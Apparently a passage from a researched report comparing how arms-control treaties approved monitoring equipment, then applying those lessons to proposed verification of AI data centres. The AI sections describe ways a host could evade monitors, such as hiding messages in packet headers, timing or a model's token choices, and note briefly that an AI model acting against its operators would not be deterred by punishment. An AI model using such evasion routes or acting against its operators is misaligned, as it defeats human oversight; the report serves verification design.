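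The exercises also showed that security assessments of proposed equipment vary by facility. Those at Pantex, the American plant that hosted an exercise in 2006, and Burghfield, which hosted the one in 2008, differed over video surveillance, electrical power and measurement techniques. Since these differences arose even between two allies, a single certification standard for all sites may be hard to write. Kouzes and colleagues likewise expected the inspector, the host and the plant's operator to go through several rounds before settling the procedures for a particular facility.

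Britain and the United States are allowed to share nuclear weapons secrets under a 1958 agreement, so a leak during these exercises would not have been a disaster. This let them try instruments on real warheads, which would be very hard for rivals to do. It also meant that they had less to fear from each other than a host and inspector would under a real treaty.

The Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, which adds Norway and Sweden, has tested the conflict between certification and authentication more directly. The four countries started with a role-playing inspection, described in *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (2019). In June 2022 they completed the Data Authentication Demonstration at the Y-12 National Security Complex, a sensitive American nuclear site in Tennessee. The partners used it to study how a host's certification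 procedures affect the inspector's ability to authenticate the data (Brotz, Connolly and colleagues, *2022 Data Authentication Demonstration*, 2023). They wanted to see whether the host could accept equipment from the inspector and still satisfy its own safety and security rules.

For this they used a wired version of the Chain of Custody Item Monitor, an electronic seal from Sandia. One of the other three countries supplied the seal to Y-12, so it came from the inspector's side, the reverse of the plan for Mayak. The host had to examine a foreign device before allowing it into the building, and the inspector had to trust the device's data after the host had handled it.

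The seal's design, described in *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019), gives the inspector some protection during that handling. The device digitally signs all data at the source and numbers the messages consecutively, so a missing message leaves a gap. Its enclosure destroys the secret signing key if it detects tampering, so a host that opened the device could no longer use it to produce valid messages.

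The same feature limits what the host can examine, because its security staff would destroy a device's key by opening it to look at the circuits. They would have to rely on external tests, or take apart a random sample of the devices and approve the rest. This is the Los Alamos procedure with the roles exchanged, and the same arithmetic applies. The host would now need the good laboratory, because it would be looking for a device that the inspector had built to leak information.

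The Y-12 demonstration tested the procedures more realistically than it tested how a suspicious host and inspector would behave. The seal was an American design, so the American host was examining technology that its own laboratory understood. A seal also only shows whether someone has disturbed an item, while a detector collects secret information about a warhead. A host would probably fear an inspector's detector more and ask for stricter checks, which would give the inspector more reason to wonder what had happened to the device.

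The Quad has since turned to equipment that stays in place. Norway's radiation and nuclear safety authority (DSA, 2024) reported on an exercise at Sandia with about 40 participants, in which a facility no longer in daily use stood in for a plant that produces and dismantles nuclear weapons. The exercise introduced continuous monitoring, whereas earlier ones had concentrated on individual inspections. Inspectors can check a visiting instrument before each use, but equipment that runs all year has no breaks between uses for such checks. Kouzes and colleagues concluded that the inspector would have to re-authenticate this equipment without getting in the way of the plant's work. The parties would have to agree on those checks before installing the equipment, while they could still change its design to allow them.

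## What happened when treaties fixed equipment rules in advance

Some treaties set rules for monitoring equipment years before anyone presented a particular instrument for approval. The fullest precedent is the 1992 Treaty on Open Skies, which limited the resolution of aircraft cameras and set out how to test it. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, American and Soviet negotiators went further and wrote the specification of one X-ray machine into an agreement. In both cases, a government still delayed equipment that the rules appeared to allow.

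### Limits on what a camera can see

The Open Skies treaty lets its members photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft. The inspecting country gives at least 72 hours' notice and presents a flight plan. The host country may ask for changes on safety grounds, but according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017), the host may not close off territory for any other reason. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, but the treaty remains in force for the other members.

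The main articles in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on Open Skies* limit the ground resolution of each kind of sensor, because a host that cannot close its airspace wants some control over how much the aircraft can see. Ground resolution is the smallest distance at which two objects still appear separate.

| Sensor | Sharpest resolution allowed |
|---|---|
| Optical cameras | 30 centimetres |
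| Video cameras | 30 centimetres |
| Infra-red line scanners | 50 centimetres |
| Sideways-looking radar | 3 metres |

These limits apply to performance, so they do not favour any manufacturer or model. Because the sensors must also be commercially available to all members, a suspicious government can buy the same camera and study it at home.

Other rules are meant to stop the aircraft from collecting more than the agreed pictures. It may not carry equipment for collecting other electronic signals. Its sensors must have covers that can be removed only from outside the aircraft, so the crew cannot take pictures on the way to the agreed route. The host's monitors fly with the inspectors, normally one at each sensor control station. Afterwards both countries get the pictures, and any other member can request copies.

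The host may also insist on supplying the aircraft, and could then fit cameras too poor to show anything useful. The treaty protects the inspector by requiring the host in that case to provide sensors of every category at the maximum permitted capability. The limit on sensor capability therefore also serves as a minimum when the host supplies the aircraft.

All this is much easier than inspecting a warhead, because the host sees everything the inspector sees. The parties need no information barrier, and they can judge a camera by its pictures.

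### From the first notice to the signatures

The treaty calls its acceptance procedure "certification", but the procedure does the work of both certification and authentication. Other members learn that a camera cannot see more than it should, and they also learn whether its pictures are as good as its owner claims. The steps are in an annex, which appears in Likumi.lv's *Treaty on Open Skies*, a copy on Latvia's legal portal:

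1. At least 60 days before the tests, the owner of the aircraft tells all members where it will hold them and names a period of seven days. The other members have ten days to say whether they will take part. Unless they agree otherwise, no more than 40 people may come, with at most four from any one country.
2. At least 14 days before the tests, the owner sends the participants a description of each part of every sensor, with photographs and operating instructions.
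3. The participants examine the aircraft on the ground for up to three periods of eight hours.
4. The owner makes one test flight with participants on board.
5. The owner and the participants study the results together and write a report.

The owner also has to supply technical data on each sensor. For a camera, this includes the field of view, exposure times, filters, and the focal length and resolving power of each lens. For sensors that do not use film, according to the Government of Canada's copy of the treaty, it includes the model of the recording equipment, its recording rate and capacity, and its data storage format.

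On the ground, participants compare the installed sensors with this information and watch each one operate. They may take measurements but may not damage or alter anything. The owner must open panels where necessary and provide power, and may not read the participants' notes. Both sides check a list of the visitors' equipment to confirm that none of it stays on board.

This kind of examination can show that the sensors match their description, but it would be a weak test for a hidden switch, because nobody takes a camera apart or takes one home from the aircraft. The treaty relies more on the later safeguards, since a camera that behaved differently on a real flight would still produce pictures the host could see.

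The test flight measures resolution. In clear daylight, the aircraft flies over targets painted with groups of black and white bars of different widths, and analysts look for the narrowest bars they can tell apart. Resolution gets worse as the aircraft climbs, so an aircraft with a sharp camera can meet the limit by flying higher. The test therefore sets a minimum height for each camera.

A simplified example shows how this works. If the smallest details that a camera can separate on its film are a distance *d* apart, the matching distance on the ground is

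*G* = *d* × *h* / *f*

where *h* is the height of the aircraft and *f* is the focal length of the lens. With *d* at 0.015 millimetres and *f* at 150 millimetres, the camera resolves 20 centimetres from 2,000 metres, which is too sharp, and 30 centimetres from 3,000 metres. Its minimum height would be 3,000 metres. The same camera could not pass or fail without reference to a height, so the report has to record one.

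Under the annex, the aircraft and its sensors count as certified unless the owner and the participants cannot agree on the contents of the report. In that case, the aircraft may not make observation flights until they settle the matter. Members that did not attend have no right to reject the conclusions. If no other member attends, the owner carries out the flight and writes the report alone.

These rules reward participation, but they let any participant block an aircraft indefinitely. The annex sets no deadline for resolving a disagreement and does not require an objecting participant to cite a failed test or give any other reason. Members can take a dispute to the treaty's Open Skies Consultative Commission, but the Commission works by consensus, so the objecting country can also block a decision there.

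Approval covers a type of aircraft with a given set of sensors, and the owner has to present only one example. Inspections before each flight then check the individual aircraft. If a member suspects that a sensor differs from the approved one, the owner must correct the problem and, on request, prove the fix on a demonstration flight. To change a sensor, the owner must give 90 days' notice and have the new one certified. Members can therefore adopt new equipment without renegotiating the limits each time.

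### What the negotiators left to a committee

The treaty set the limits in 1992, but its annex left the Consultative Commission to decide exactly how to calculate whether a sensor met them. The annex describes the black and white bars for optical cameras in some detail, including a minimum contrast of 5 to 1, but the Commission still had to choose the targets for infra-red scanners and the arrangement of reflectors for radar.

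The treaty allows radar a resolution of three metres under one method of calculation, which it equates to distinguishing two reflectors five metres apart under another. Parties that had agreed only on "three metres", without specifying the method, could have disagreed about whether a particular radar was legal, even if they had the same measurements.

Members also could not use infra-red scanners until the end of the third year after the year in which the treaty took effect, unless the inspector and host agreed otherwise. This gave the Commission time to work out the tests without delaying flights that used ordinary cameras. Postponing the equipment whose tests are unfinished is sensible, but it works only when inspectors can do something useful with the equipment that is ready.

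The Commission may also agree on new categories of sensor or better capabilities without a formal amendment. This power mattered more as cameras improved. By 2017, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, anyone could buy satellite images with a resolution of 25 centimetres. The treaty still limited resolution to 30 centimetres, so the images it allowed were less detailed than those already on sale.

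### Russia's digital cameras

Many of the treaty's procedures assume that cameras use film. For example, the owner has to provide specifications for the film and the machines that develop it before the ground examination. But the treaty also allows sensors that record on other media, and its labeling system includes a code for digital tape. Digital cameras therefore required different evidence but no new resolution limit.

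The treaty's members certified a Russian aircraft, the An-30, for digital equipment in 2014, and most of them were beginning to replace film by 2017. In 2016 Russia sought approval to fly digital cameras over the United States on a larger aircraft, the Tu-154M. Some American military and intelligence officials objected that this would help Russia gather intelligence. They could not easily argue that the cameras failed the criteria, because a digital camera had to respect the same 30-centimetre limit as a film camera. Their objection was closer to a complaint about the criteria themselves, or about how much Russia gained from the treaty.

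The clearest test of the procedure involved another Russian aircraft, the Tu-214ON, which experts examined from 2 to 11 September 2018. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that representatives of 22 countries signed the report and that only the United States abstained. An American representative signed on 24 September, during a session of the Consultative Commission. Sergei Ryzhkov, the Russian defence official who announced this, said that all of Russia's types of observation aircraft, including the An-30B and the Tu-154M, now had permission to fly over other members.

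TASS gave no reason for the American abstention and did not mention a failed measurement, a missing document, or any change to the aircraft or its cameras between the two dates. Its account shows only that the United States accepted in late September what it had not been ready to accept thirteen days earlier. The United States may have wanted time to study the results in Washington, or it may have hesitated for political reasons. The treaty's rules make these explanations hard to distinguish, since an objecting country does not have to say which part of the report it disputes.

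The delay did little harm in this case. But 22 signatures were not enough to complete the procedure, even though the limits were 26 years old and the tests were over. A rule requiring the objecting country to name the disputed criterion would have given Russia a specific objection to answer, though it would not have forced the United States to sign.

### An X-ray machine written into an agreement

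The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of roughly 300 to 3,400 miles. The Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missile but could keep producing the similar, longer-range SS-25. SS-25s left a factory at Votkinsk by rail in closed canisters. American inspectors lived beside the factory and watched its gate, because an SS-20 could have left in a canister declared to hold an SS-25.

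The Americans wanted to X-ray the canisters with a machine called CargoScan. It would show the size of the missile's second stage, which was enough to tell the two types apart. The Soviet Union accepted the principle but did not want Americans to see any more of the SS-25 than they needed.

The parties settled the details in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, dated 21 December 1989 and reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. It names the makers of the imaging system and the X-ray source, and specifies the X-ray energies, pulse length, maximum dose rate and the speed at which the railcar should pass the beam. Each point in the image would represent 7.2 millimetres.

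The agreement also limited what the image could show. The cylindrical part of the second stage was 307 centimetres long, and the image could extend 25 centimetres beyond one end and 7 beyond the other. Inspectors could see only the top and bottom edges of the missile, more than 69.5 centimetres from its centre line. This hid the middle, where the image might have revealed most about the design. To ensure this, the inspectors adjusted the height of the X-ray detectors using figures from the host, and the host checked the adjustment.

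Limiting the X-ray beam to a permitted zone of the railcar was an early way of keeping a secret by not recording it. The host could check the limit independently by placing small radiation detectors on the outside of the railcar, both inside and outside the zone. If the detectors showed that the beam had gone too far, the inspectors had to erase the image while the host watched, then repeat the scan. The inspectors could not switch on the X-ray source without telling the host, and the host could measure the beam with its own equipment.

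The inspectors had protections too. They controlled the railcar's movement during the scan, turned the beam on and off, and could calibrate the machine every day. The parties had also agreed that if the machine broke down, the inspectors would have four hours to repair it, after which the railcar could normally leave without a scan. But if the host had caused the fault, the railcar had to stay until the machine worked.

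Few agreements have described one instrument in such detail, but the negotiators still put off several decisions. They had not chosen between two types of radiation detector for checking the edges of the beam, so they gave themselves three months after installation to test both, and agreed that they could use both if they still could not choose. This was a good way to leave the question open because a disagreement would not stop the work.

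The parties were less careful about poor images. If the inspectors could not tell from an image whether the canister held an SS-20, they could check whether the machine was working properly, using "objective criteria" that the parties would establish jointly during installation. The agreement does not specify what would happen if the parties failed to establish any.

It also has no final acceptance test for CargoScan and no rule about who could declare the machine ready. Its general rule for equipment allows inspectors to begin installation and use once both sides have signed an inventory showing that the delivered items match the agreed list. A matching inventory does not prove that the finished machine keeps its beam within the permitted zone, which was what the host most wanted to know.

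### Missiles that left without a scan

In June 1989, Soviet officials still had to approve CargoScan's technical documents and later its equipment and operating procedures, according to a history of the inspections published by the Federation of American Scientists. The December agreement authorised the equipment and procedures. The Americans seem to have thought this completed the approval, while the Soviets still expected to approve the installed machine.

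In late February 1990 Soviet officials raised several concerns, including how the Americans stored magnetic tapes, how the two sides would operate the machine together, and whether the X-rays were safe. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history, the American site commander, Roy Peterson, answered them point by point and cited the treaty and the agreement as his authority, but the Soviet officials disagreed.

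Each concern touched something that the agreement had partly covered. Under the agreement, the images would be "permanently stored at the portal" (the monitoring area at the factory gate), and the equipment list included a tape drive. But the imaging procedures did not specify who would hold the tapes. They divided the work between the two sides step by step, but the sides could still argue about how to carry out each step.

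On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory. The inspectors measured it by hand and asked to scan it. The Soviet officials refused because they had not agreed that CargoScan was ready. The two sides put the railcar in a building inside the American compound, where the inspectors watched it constantly while the two governments discussed the problem.

It stayed there until the evening of 9 March, when the factory's officials said they were taking it away. Two more railcars carrying missiles left the same day. The inspectors examined both by hand but could not scan them, and objected. Peterson declared that the Soviet Union had denied the United States its rights under the treaty.

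In *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets*, the Los Angeles Times reported that the Soviet side thought some technical details did not precisely match the agreement's description. Their underlying fear was that the machine would photograph more of the missile than necessary. If that fear was behind the objection, the long specification had worked against the inspectors, because the host could claim a mismatch on any of its numbers. A vaguer agreement would probably have been worse, since the parties would have had no shared description to compare with the machine.

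James Baker, the American secretary of state, protested to Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister. According to the newspaper, this was probably the highest-level complaint yet about the INF Treaty. A small group of experts from each side then spent five days at Votkinsk reviewing the machine and its procedures. They agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns and kept CargoScan within the limits of the December agreement. By the end of March, the inspectors were scanning railcars.

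The experts needed only five days, which suggests that the technical differences were modest. The parties could perhaps have found them earlier by testing the finished machine together on a dummy canister before the first missile arrived. They would then have argued over the differences with no railcar waiting to leave and no foreign ministers involved.

The treaty already gave the inspectors the right to open some canisters, eight a year according to the Los Angeles Times, and during the dispute they used it on the railcar they had been watching. This was only a partial substitute for the scans, which were supposed to cover every declared missile.

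### Who loses when the equipment is late

At Votkinsk, the Soviet host gained from delay because, until it accepted the machine, missiles could leave with less inspection than the parties had planned.

The same agreement set different terms for Magna, Utah, where Soviet inspectors monitored a factory that had made parts for American missiles. The Soviet Union had a right to install its own imaging equipment there, but the parties agreed to do without it for the time being and let Soviet inspectors look directly at every missile stage above a certain size as it left the factory.

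Either party could end this arrangement. If the United States did so, the Soviet Union would install an imaging machine, and the parties would have nine months to agree on how to use it. Soviet inspectors would keep their right to look inside for at least those nine months, and for longer if the machine was not yet working. If the United States delayed approval, it would therefore have to keep showing inspectors its missile stages. This gave it a reason to help get the equipment accepted, which the Soviet Union did not have as host at Votkinsk.

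The Magna arrangement shows that an agreement can discourage refusal without removing the right to refuse. This works only if there is a more intrusive method to fall back on and the host is willing to accept it temporarily. A warhead's owner would be unlikely to let inspectors look inside because an information barrier was late.

### The neutron detectors of 1989

American inspectors also needed to check SS-25 canisters at missile bases. The agreement allowed them to bring neutron detectors for this, because the missiles' warheads gave off neutrons in different patterns. The rules for these detectors resembled part of the procedure that Los Alamos proposed about twenty years later, with the roles reversed.

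The inspectors first had to bring three detectors into the Soviet Union. The host chose one, bought it and had 30 days to study it. The other two stayed in storage that neither side could open alone. The host could later partly disassemble those two in the inspectors' presence, using non-destructive methods, and the inspectors could then test whether they still worked. Inspectors who had rigged one detector therefore risked having the host choose that one to study.

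The parties then had to establish what detector readings a genuine missile produced. The host would present nine canisters each of SS-20s and SS-25s, and the inspectors would choose two of each type. After measuring them, they would pick one canister of each type for the host to open, to confirm that the reference missiles were real.

The agreement also set the pass mark. Inspectors took two readings at each point and repeated them if they differed by more than 30 per cent. In a later inspection, a canister passed if every result was within 50 per cent of the matching SS-25 measurement. If any result fell outside that range, the host had to open the canister. Even if every canister passed, the inspectors could choose one for the host to open.

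A red light therefore led to a second check before anyone accused the host of cheating. The wide 50 per cent margin allowed for differences between missiles, and the right to open one canister made it risky for the host to use that margin to cheat.

The agreement was weaker on an earlier step, the host's approval of the detector. After its 30 days with the purchased detector, the host would tell the inspectors whether they could use the devices. The agreement specifies how to read the detector, down to the number of points on a measuring grid, but it gives no criteria for approving it, and the host could reject it without explaining why.

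The agreement settles less about the Soviet detectors. It gives a few basic characteristics of one model, such as its sensitivity and measuring times, and requires the parties to agree on additional characteristics and the method of use before using it.

### Lists of brands and lists of functions

The agreement lists most of the other INF equipment by make and model, including computers, printers, measuring tapes, cameras, and even the torches and magnetic compasses that inspectors could carry. To check a delivery, the host only has to compare the labels with the text.

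A list of specific equipment also goes out of date. The agreement let inspectors replace an item during maintenance or repair if the parties agreed at the time that the new one had a similar purpose and characteristics. This avoided a formal amendment but gave the host another chance to object. The resolution limits in Open Skies went out of date more slowly because a new camera did not have to resemble an old one.

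A more general INF rule covered any equipment that inspectors brought. The host could examine it on arrival and object that it was not on the agreed list or could "perform functions unconnected with the inspection requirements". The inspectors could explain why they needed it, but the host's escort made the initial decision. If the escort remained unconvinced, the equipment stayed behind, and both sides had to explain their positions in writing to their authorities.

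That test of unconnected functions would be hard for modern electronics to pass. Almost any programmable device can do something besides its assigned job, so a host could reject nearly all of them while applying the rule correctly.

### Chemical weapons, nuclear tests and New START

Three later treaties divided the decisions in other ways. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened in 1996, each give an international secretariat much of the responsibility for equipment. New START, signed in 2010, was again between the United States and Russia alone.

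| Rules | Fixed early | Left open | Where delay or refusal can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons inspections | Inspectors may bring approved equipment that the secretariat considers necessary | The list of equipment, which the members approve in conference | The conference may not agree on an item, or the host may find that an item does not match its description |
| Nuclear test inspections | The techniques that inspectors may use | The list of equipment, which the members approve at their first conference | The first conference cannot meet until the treaty takes effect |
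| Nuclear test monitoring stations | The types of station and their places | The detailed technical requirements | The country where a station stands may be slow to build it or to send data |
| New START radiation detectors | The purpose of the measurement and the procedure for it | Later technical changes, which a joint commission can settle | The host examines the equipment when it arrives |

The chemical weapons rules come closest to admitting an instrument on the basis of criteria agreed in advance. Under the convention's Verification Annex, the secretariat calibrates and approves the equipment, keeps it in its custody, and attaches documents and devices that show it is approved. The host may inspect each item on arrival and exclude any that lacks this proof or does not meet the approved description.

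The host therefore checks only that the instrument is the approved one and cannot reconsider the approval, which gives it much less power than the INF escort had. This arrangement works partly because the members have already had a chance to object in conference, and partly because the equipment belongs to an organisation rather than a rival state. Two hostile governments that wanted the same arrangement would have to create such an organisation, or find one that both trusted to keep the instruments.

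The test-ban treaty follows a similar plan for inspections at the site of a suspected explosion. Its secretariat certifies that the equipment has been properly calibrated and protected, and the host can check the seals and documents. But the treaty has not taken effect, because several of the 44 named countries that must ratify it have not done so. Technical staff can draft the equipment list in the meantime, but the conference that would approve it has never met.

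The treaty's monitoring network has made more progress because a preparatory commission has been building it without waiting for the treaty to take effect. The network is planned to have 321 stations, which monitor the ground, oceans and air for signs of explosions or check for radioactive particles. The commission's technical secretariat certifies a station after checking that the installed equipment meets the requirements and that it sends authenticated data to Vienna. Most stations are now certified.

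Here an outside body tests a finished installation against written requirements, which was the step missing at Votkinsk. But the host's position is easier, because few countries would regard a seismometer's readings as secrets comparable to the inside of a missile. A seismometer measures ground vibrations, and its readings go to all the participating states. The host can still cause delay without disputing any test result, by not finishing the station or by interrupting its data.

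New START used radiation detectors for the narrow purpose of checking objects that the host declared non-nuclear but that could be mistaken for nuclear warheads. Inspectors could check that such an object, whether on a missile or at a base, emitted no more neutrons than the background level. If the declaration was correct, the host had no warhead signature to hide, so the parties could use fairly simple detectors without an information barrier.

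The joint commission gave the two governments a place to settle technical questions, but it could not keep inspections going when the governments no longer wanted them. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

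## The equipment proposed for monitoring AI computing

The equipment governments would need to monitor AI data centres depends on what an agreement restricts. To check a cap on the number of AI chips, inspectors would need to do little more than count them. A rule about which models may run on those chips is much harder to check, because a data centre looks the same from outside whichever model it is running.

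### What an agreement might need checked

In his working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya gives examples of rules that the United States and China might agree on. Developers would report their models during and after training. Only models on an approved list could be deployed, even inside the company that made them, and some uses, such as fraud, would be banned.

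To enforce such rules, an inspector has to find out which model produced which output, whether the chips were training a new model or serving users (inference), and whether they did any undeclared work. Baker and colleagues distinguish undeclared work in known data centres from work in hidden ones. A device on a cable can't find a hidden data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes finding hidden data centres by tracking chips through the supply chain, and Baker and colleagues would add whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work.

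The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists, among the things outsiders can verify now or in the near future, how much computing is done, where it is done, and how it is divided between training and inference. One way to separate training from inference is to limit how fast data can enter and leave a group of chips, because groups that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering users in text takes very little. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow one to everything else. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits distinguished training from inference. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a device that would enforce a limit averaged over a minute or an hour.

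Such a device measures only the volume of traffic, so it handles few of the host's secrets, but it can't distinguish an approved model from a banned one. Cankaya considers such coarse measures insufficient and wants evidence that identifies every piece of computing work. A commenter on the version of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute* posted on the forum LessWrong thought this too ambitious for now and preferred cheap, coarse checks that could be in place sooner. An agreement that restricted only training could begin with such checks, but the rules in Cankaya's examples need something like his system.

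### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a user sends a question to a chatbot whose model runs in a monitored data centre. In Cankaya's design, the question reaches a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips through a cable fitted with a network tap. The answer leaves through the same cable as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The tap divides the traffic into groups of packets, without identifying where the question begins or ends, and computes a hash commitment for each group. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the host keeps the traffic and a manifest listing which hashes belong to which question, answer or file.

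The inspector's tap handles all the traffic on the cable, so the host has to be sure that it sends out only hashes. An optical splitter gives the host a copy of the tap's output, which the host compares with hashes computed from its own record of the traffic. A rigged tap could still hide a message in the timing of its output or in some property of the light. The hashes therefore pass through a device controlled by the host, which converts the light into electrical signals and back, and sends the hashes out on its own schedule. A second splitter returns this output to the inspector's tap, which can confirm that the host's device didn't change the hashes. The tap doesn't report the time, because the last digits of a precise time could carry a message. Instead, each party records when the hashes arrive.

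The host could also hide messages in the headers of its own packets, where some fields can hold almost any value. In the tap that Cankaya and colleagues designed, a component called an active warden overwrites these fields. Some of the new values must be unpredictable, because an attacker who can guess them can hijack the connection. But whoever chose those values could use them to send a message, so each party supplies its own number generator. Both generators commit to their numbers before revealing them, and the warden combines the two bit by bit, writing a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match. If the host's generator produces 0110 and the inspector's produces 1010, the warden uses 1100. Neither party can control the result as long as the other's numbers are random.

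Weeks or months later, the inspector may select the hashes of this request in a random challenge. The challenge travels over a one-way link into an evaluation environment inside the host's facility. The host then has to supply the original traffic. It can't substitute a more harmless-looking conversation, because the hashes wouldn't match. If it supplies nothing, it fails the challenge.

The evaluation environment contains at least three small computer clusters. The host, the inspector and a third party each trust a different one. All the clusters receive the same data, reassemble the question and the answer, and rerun the declared model to see whether it produces the same answer.

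That comparison is complicated because computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. The host must therefore record the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya argues that these records are enough to reproduce the original answer exactly. The clusters may need fast commercial chips to do this, and the inspector has no reason to trust those chips. Cankaya proposes giving them only the inputs and keeping the recorded answer on a small, simple processor that the inspector does trust, so that a rigged chip can't copy the answer.

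If the answers match, software checks the request against the rules. The clusters compare their verdicts, and the environment releases a verdict only if they agree. When nothing is wrong, the verdict could be just a list of the hashes the clusters examined. If the repeated calculation doesn't match or the clusters disagree, the parties have to investigate.

Cankaya treats the content of that investigation as partly political and outside the scope of his paper. But the host's own cluster is one of those that must agree, so a host that knew it was about to be caught could make its cluster disagree. This would leave the inspector with a technical dispute instead of a verdict. The parties would need a rule about how often a cluster may disagree before the inspector can treat the disagreement as a violation.

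### Deterring a cheat who has to stay hidden

The inspector would repeat only a tiny share of the host's work. Cankaya thinks this is enough because he assumes a covert adversary, a cheat who needs to stay hidden. He takes the idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A state of this kind will not cheat if

*q* × *C* > *G*

where *q* is the chance of detection, *C* is the cost of getting caught and *G* is the expected gain.

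If a share *p* of the work breaks the rules and the inspector checks *n* pieces at random, the chance of checking at least one bad piece is

*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose that one request in a thousand breaks the rules. With 300 checks, the chance of detection is about 26 per cent, so the loss from getting caught would have to be nearly four times the gain to deter cheating. With 3,000 checks, the chance rises to 95 per cent, and a loss only slightly above the gain is enough. The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the data centre, so 3,000 checks work about as well for a billion requests as for a million. The inspector can also spread the checks over time, and 300 a day for ten days give the same 95 per cent chance.

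These figures assume that the evaluation environment detects every violation it examines. If it detected only one in ten, the chance of finding a violation in the 3,000 checks would again be about 26 per cent. Checking whether an answer came from an approved model is fairly exact, but it is harder to judge reliably whether a conversation helped someone commit fraud.

False alarms are another difficulty. In the discussion on LessWrong, one critic argued that a cheat need not avoid the samples, because it could let its violations blend in with the false alarms until the inspector learned to ignore both. If one check in a thousand produced a false alarm, 3,000 checks a day would produce about three. Cankaya acknowledges that a mismatch might come from cheating, a memory fault or an error in the evaluation software. He wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms beforehand and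 to agree on successive levels of disclosure that end in a finding of either malfunction or malice. He doesn't set out those levels, although the deterrent depends heavily on them.

The assumption also has limits that better engineering can't remove. A state ready to leave the agreement no longer has to hide. Another commenter pointed out that an AI model acting against its own operators might not care about getting caught, so the threat of punishment would not deter it.

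Deterrence also protects the inspector better than the host, because the host can't recover a stolen secret by catching the thief. Cankaya therefore sets a stricter standard for the evaluation environment, where a leak of even a few bits could matter. He would accept a slow leak from the host's own chips, because the results of useful hidden computing are usually far too large to send through it.

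### The case against chips that both sides must trust

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely give up trying to build a processor that two rival states can both trust. Because attackers can conceal hardware trojans so well, he would have each state rely on its own processors and the two sides jointly inspect only the optical parts that connect them. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. A one-way link can have a laser at one end and only a light sensor at the other. Neither part contains any logic that could hide a program.

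The strongest feature of the design is that the host can check every message the inspector's tap sends, so the host doesn't need to take the tap apart to certify it. The parties would instead agree in advance on a written requirement for the tap's output, which would replace much of the examination of its circuits.

However, each state still needs processors that it trusts. Cankaya says that protecting the supply chain of some of the necessary chips, even for a single state's use, takes years and expensive infrastructure. His aim of deploying the system within months would therefore be hard to meet, unless states already have suitable chips for military purposes. He also wants the tap to run no software, and nobody has yet built an active warden from fixed circuits.

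The taps are useful only if no data leaves the data centre by another route, such as radio signals or power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections, and estimates that the materials would cost less than 1 per cent of the monitored cluster's price. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep such leaks below a thousand bits per second, but not to stop them completely.

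A much larger leak could pass through the tap inside the answers. A model usually chooses at random among several plausible next words, and the host could use those choices to encode a message. Repeating the calculation exposes most of this, but unless the repeat is exact, small unexplained differences could still hide about 0.1 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which every chip is busy and the host controls every answer.

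Training may also be harder to repeat exactly than inference, one commenter argued on LessWrong. Cankaya had already suggested in the same discussion that it probably makes sense to start with inference and audit finished models until methods for training are ready. The commenter objected that the problem of ambiguous findings would be worst in audits of finished models.

The taps make it difficult to get the results of hidden work out, but they do not stop the work itself. Cankaya suggests adding memory wipes, in which the inspector fills all of a machine's memory with random data and then asks for parts of it back. If the machine returns the data correctly and quickly enough, it has no room left for a hidden model. He estimates that this would take tens of minutes for a group's main memory and hours for its solid-state drives.

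Cankaya eventually wants to replace the evaluation environment with zero-knowledge proofs. The host's own computers would then prove that an answer came from the declared model, and none of the inspector's devices would handle the host's data. One existing method takes 803 seconds on a single chip for a 13-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. Cankaya calculates that 100 such chips in a fleet of 200,000 could complete about 11,000 proofs a day, which would be enough because the inspector checks only a small sample of requests. If all of the proofs succeeded, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules. But these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, and nobody has yet made them reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips.

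*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also tries to avoid shared chips, as Cankaya does. It proposes an "interlock" that belongs to the inspector and records commitments to encrypted traffic. The host has to show that a permitted calculation predicts the host's output well. The part of the output that the calculation can't predict sets an upper limit on how much hidden information the output could contain.

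### Attestation built into AI chips

The chip itself would be the most direct source of evidence about its work. Some chips already check at start-up that their software carries an approved signature, and can keep data encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. In a process known as attestation, such a chip could use a secret key to sign a statement of which program and model it has loaded, and the inspector would only have to check the signature.

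Baker and colleagues think this approach could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error, because it gives the fullest view of what the chips do. It would also need less equipment around the chips, and companies already use some of the features to protect their own data.

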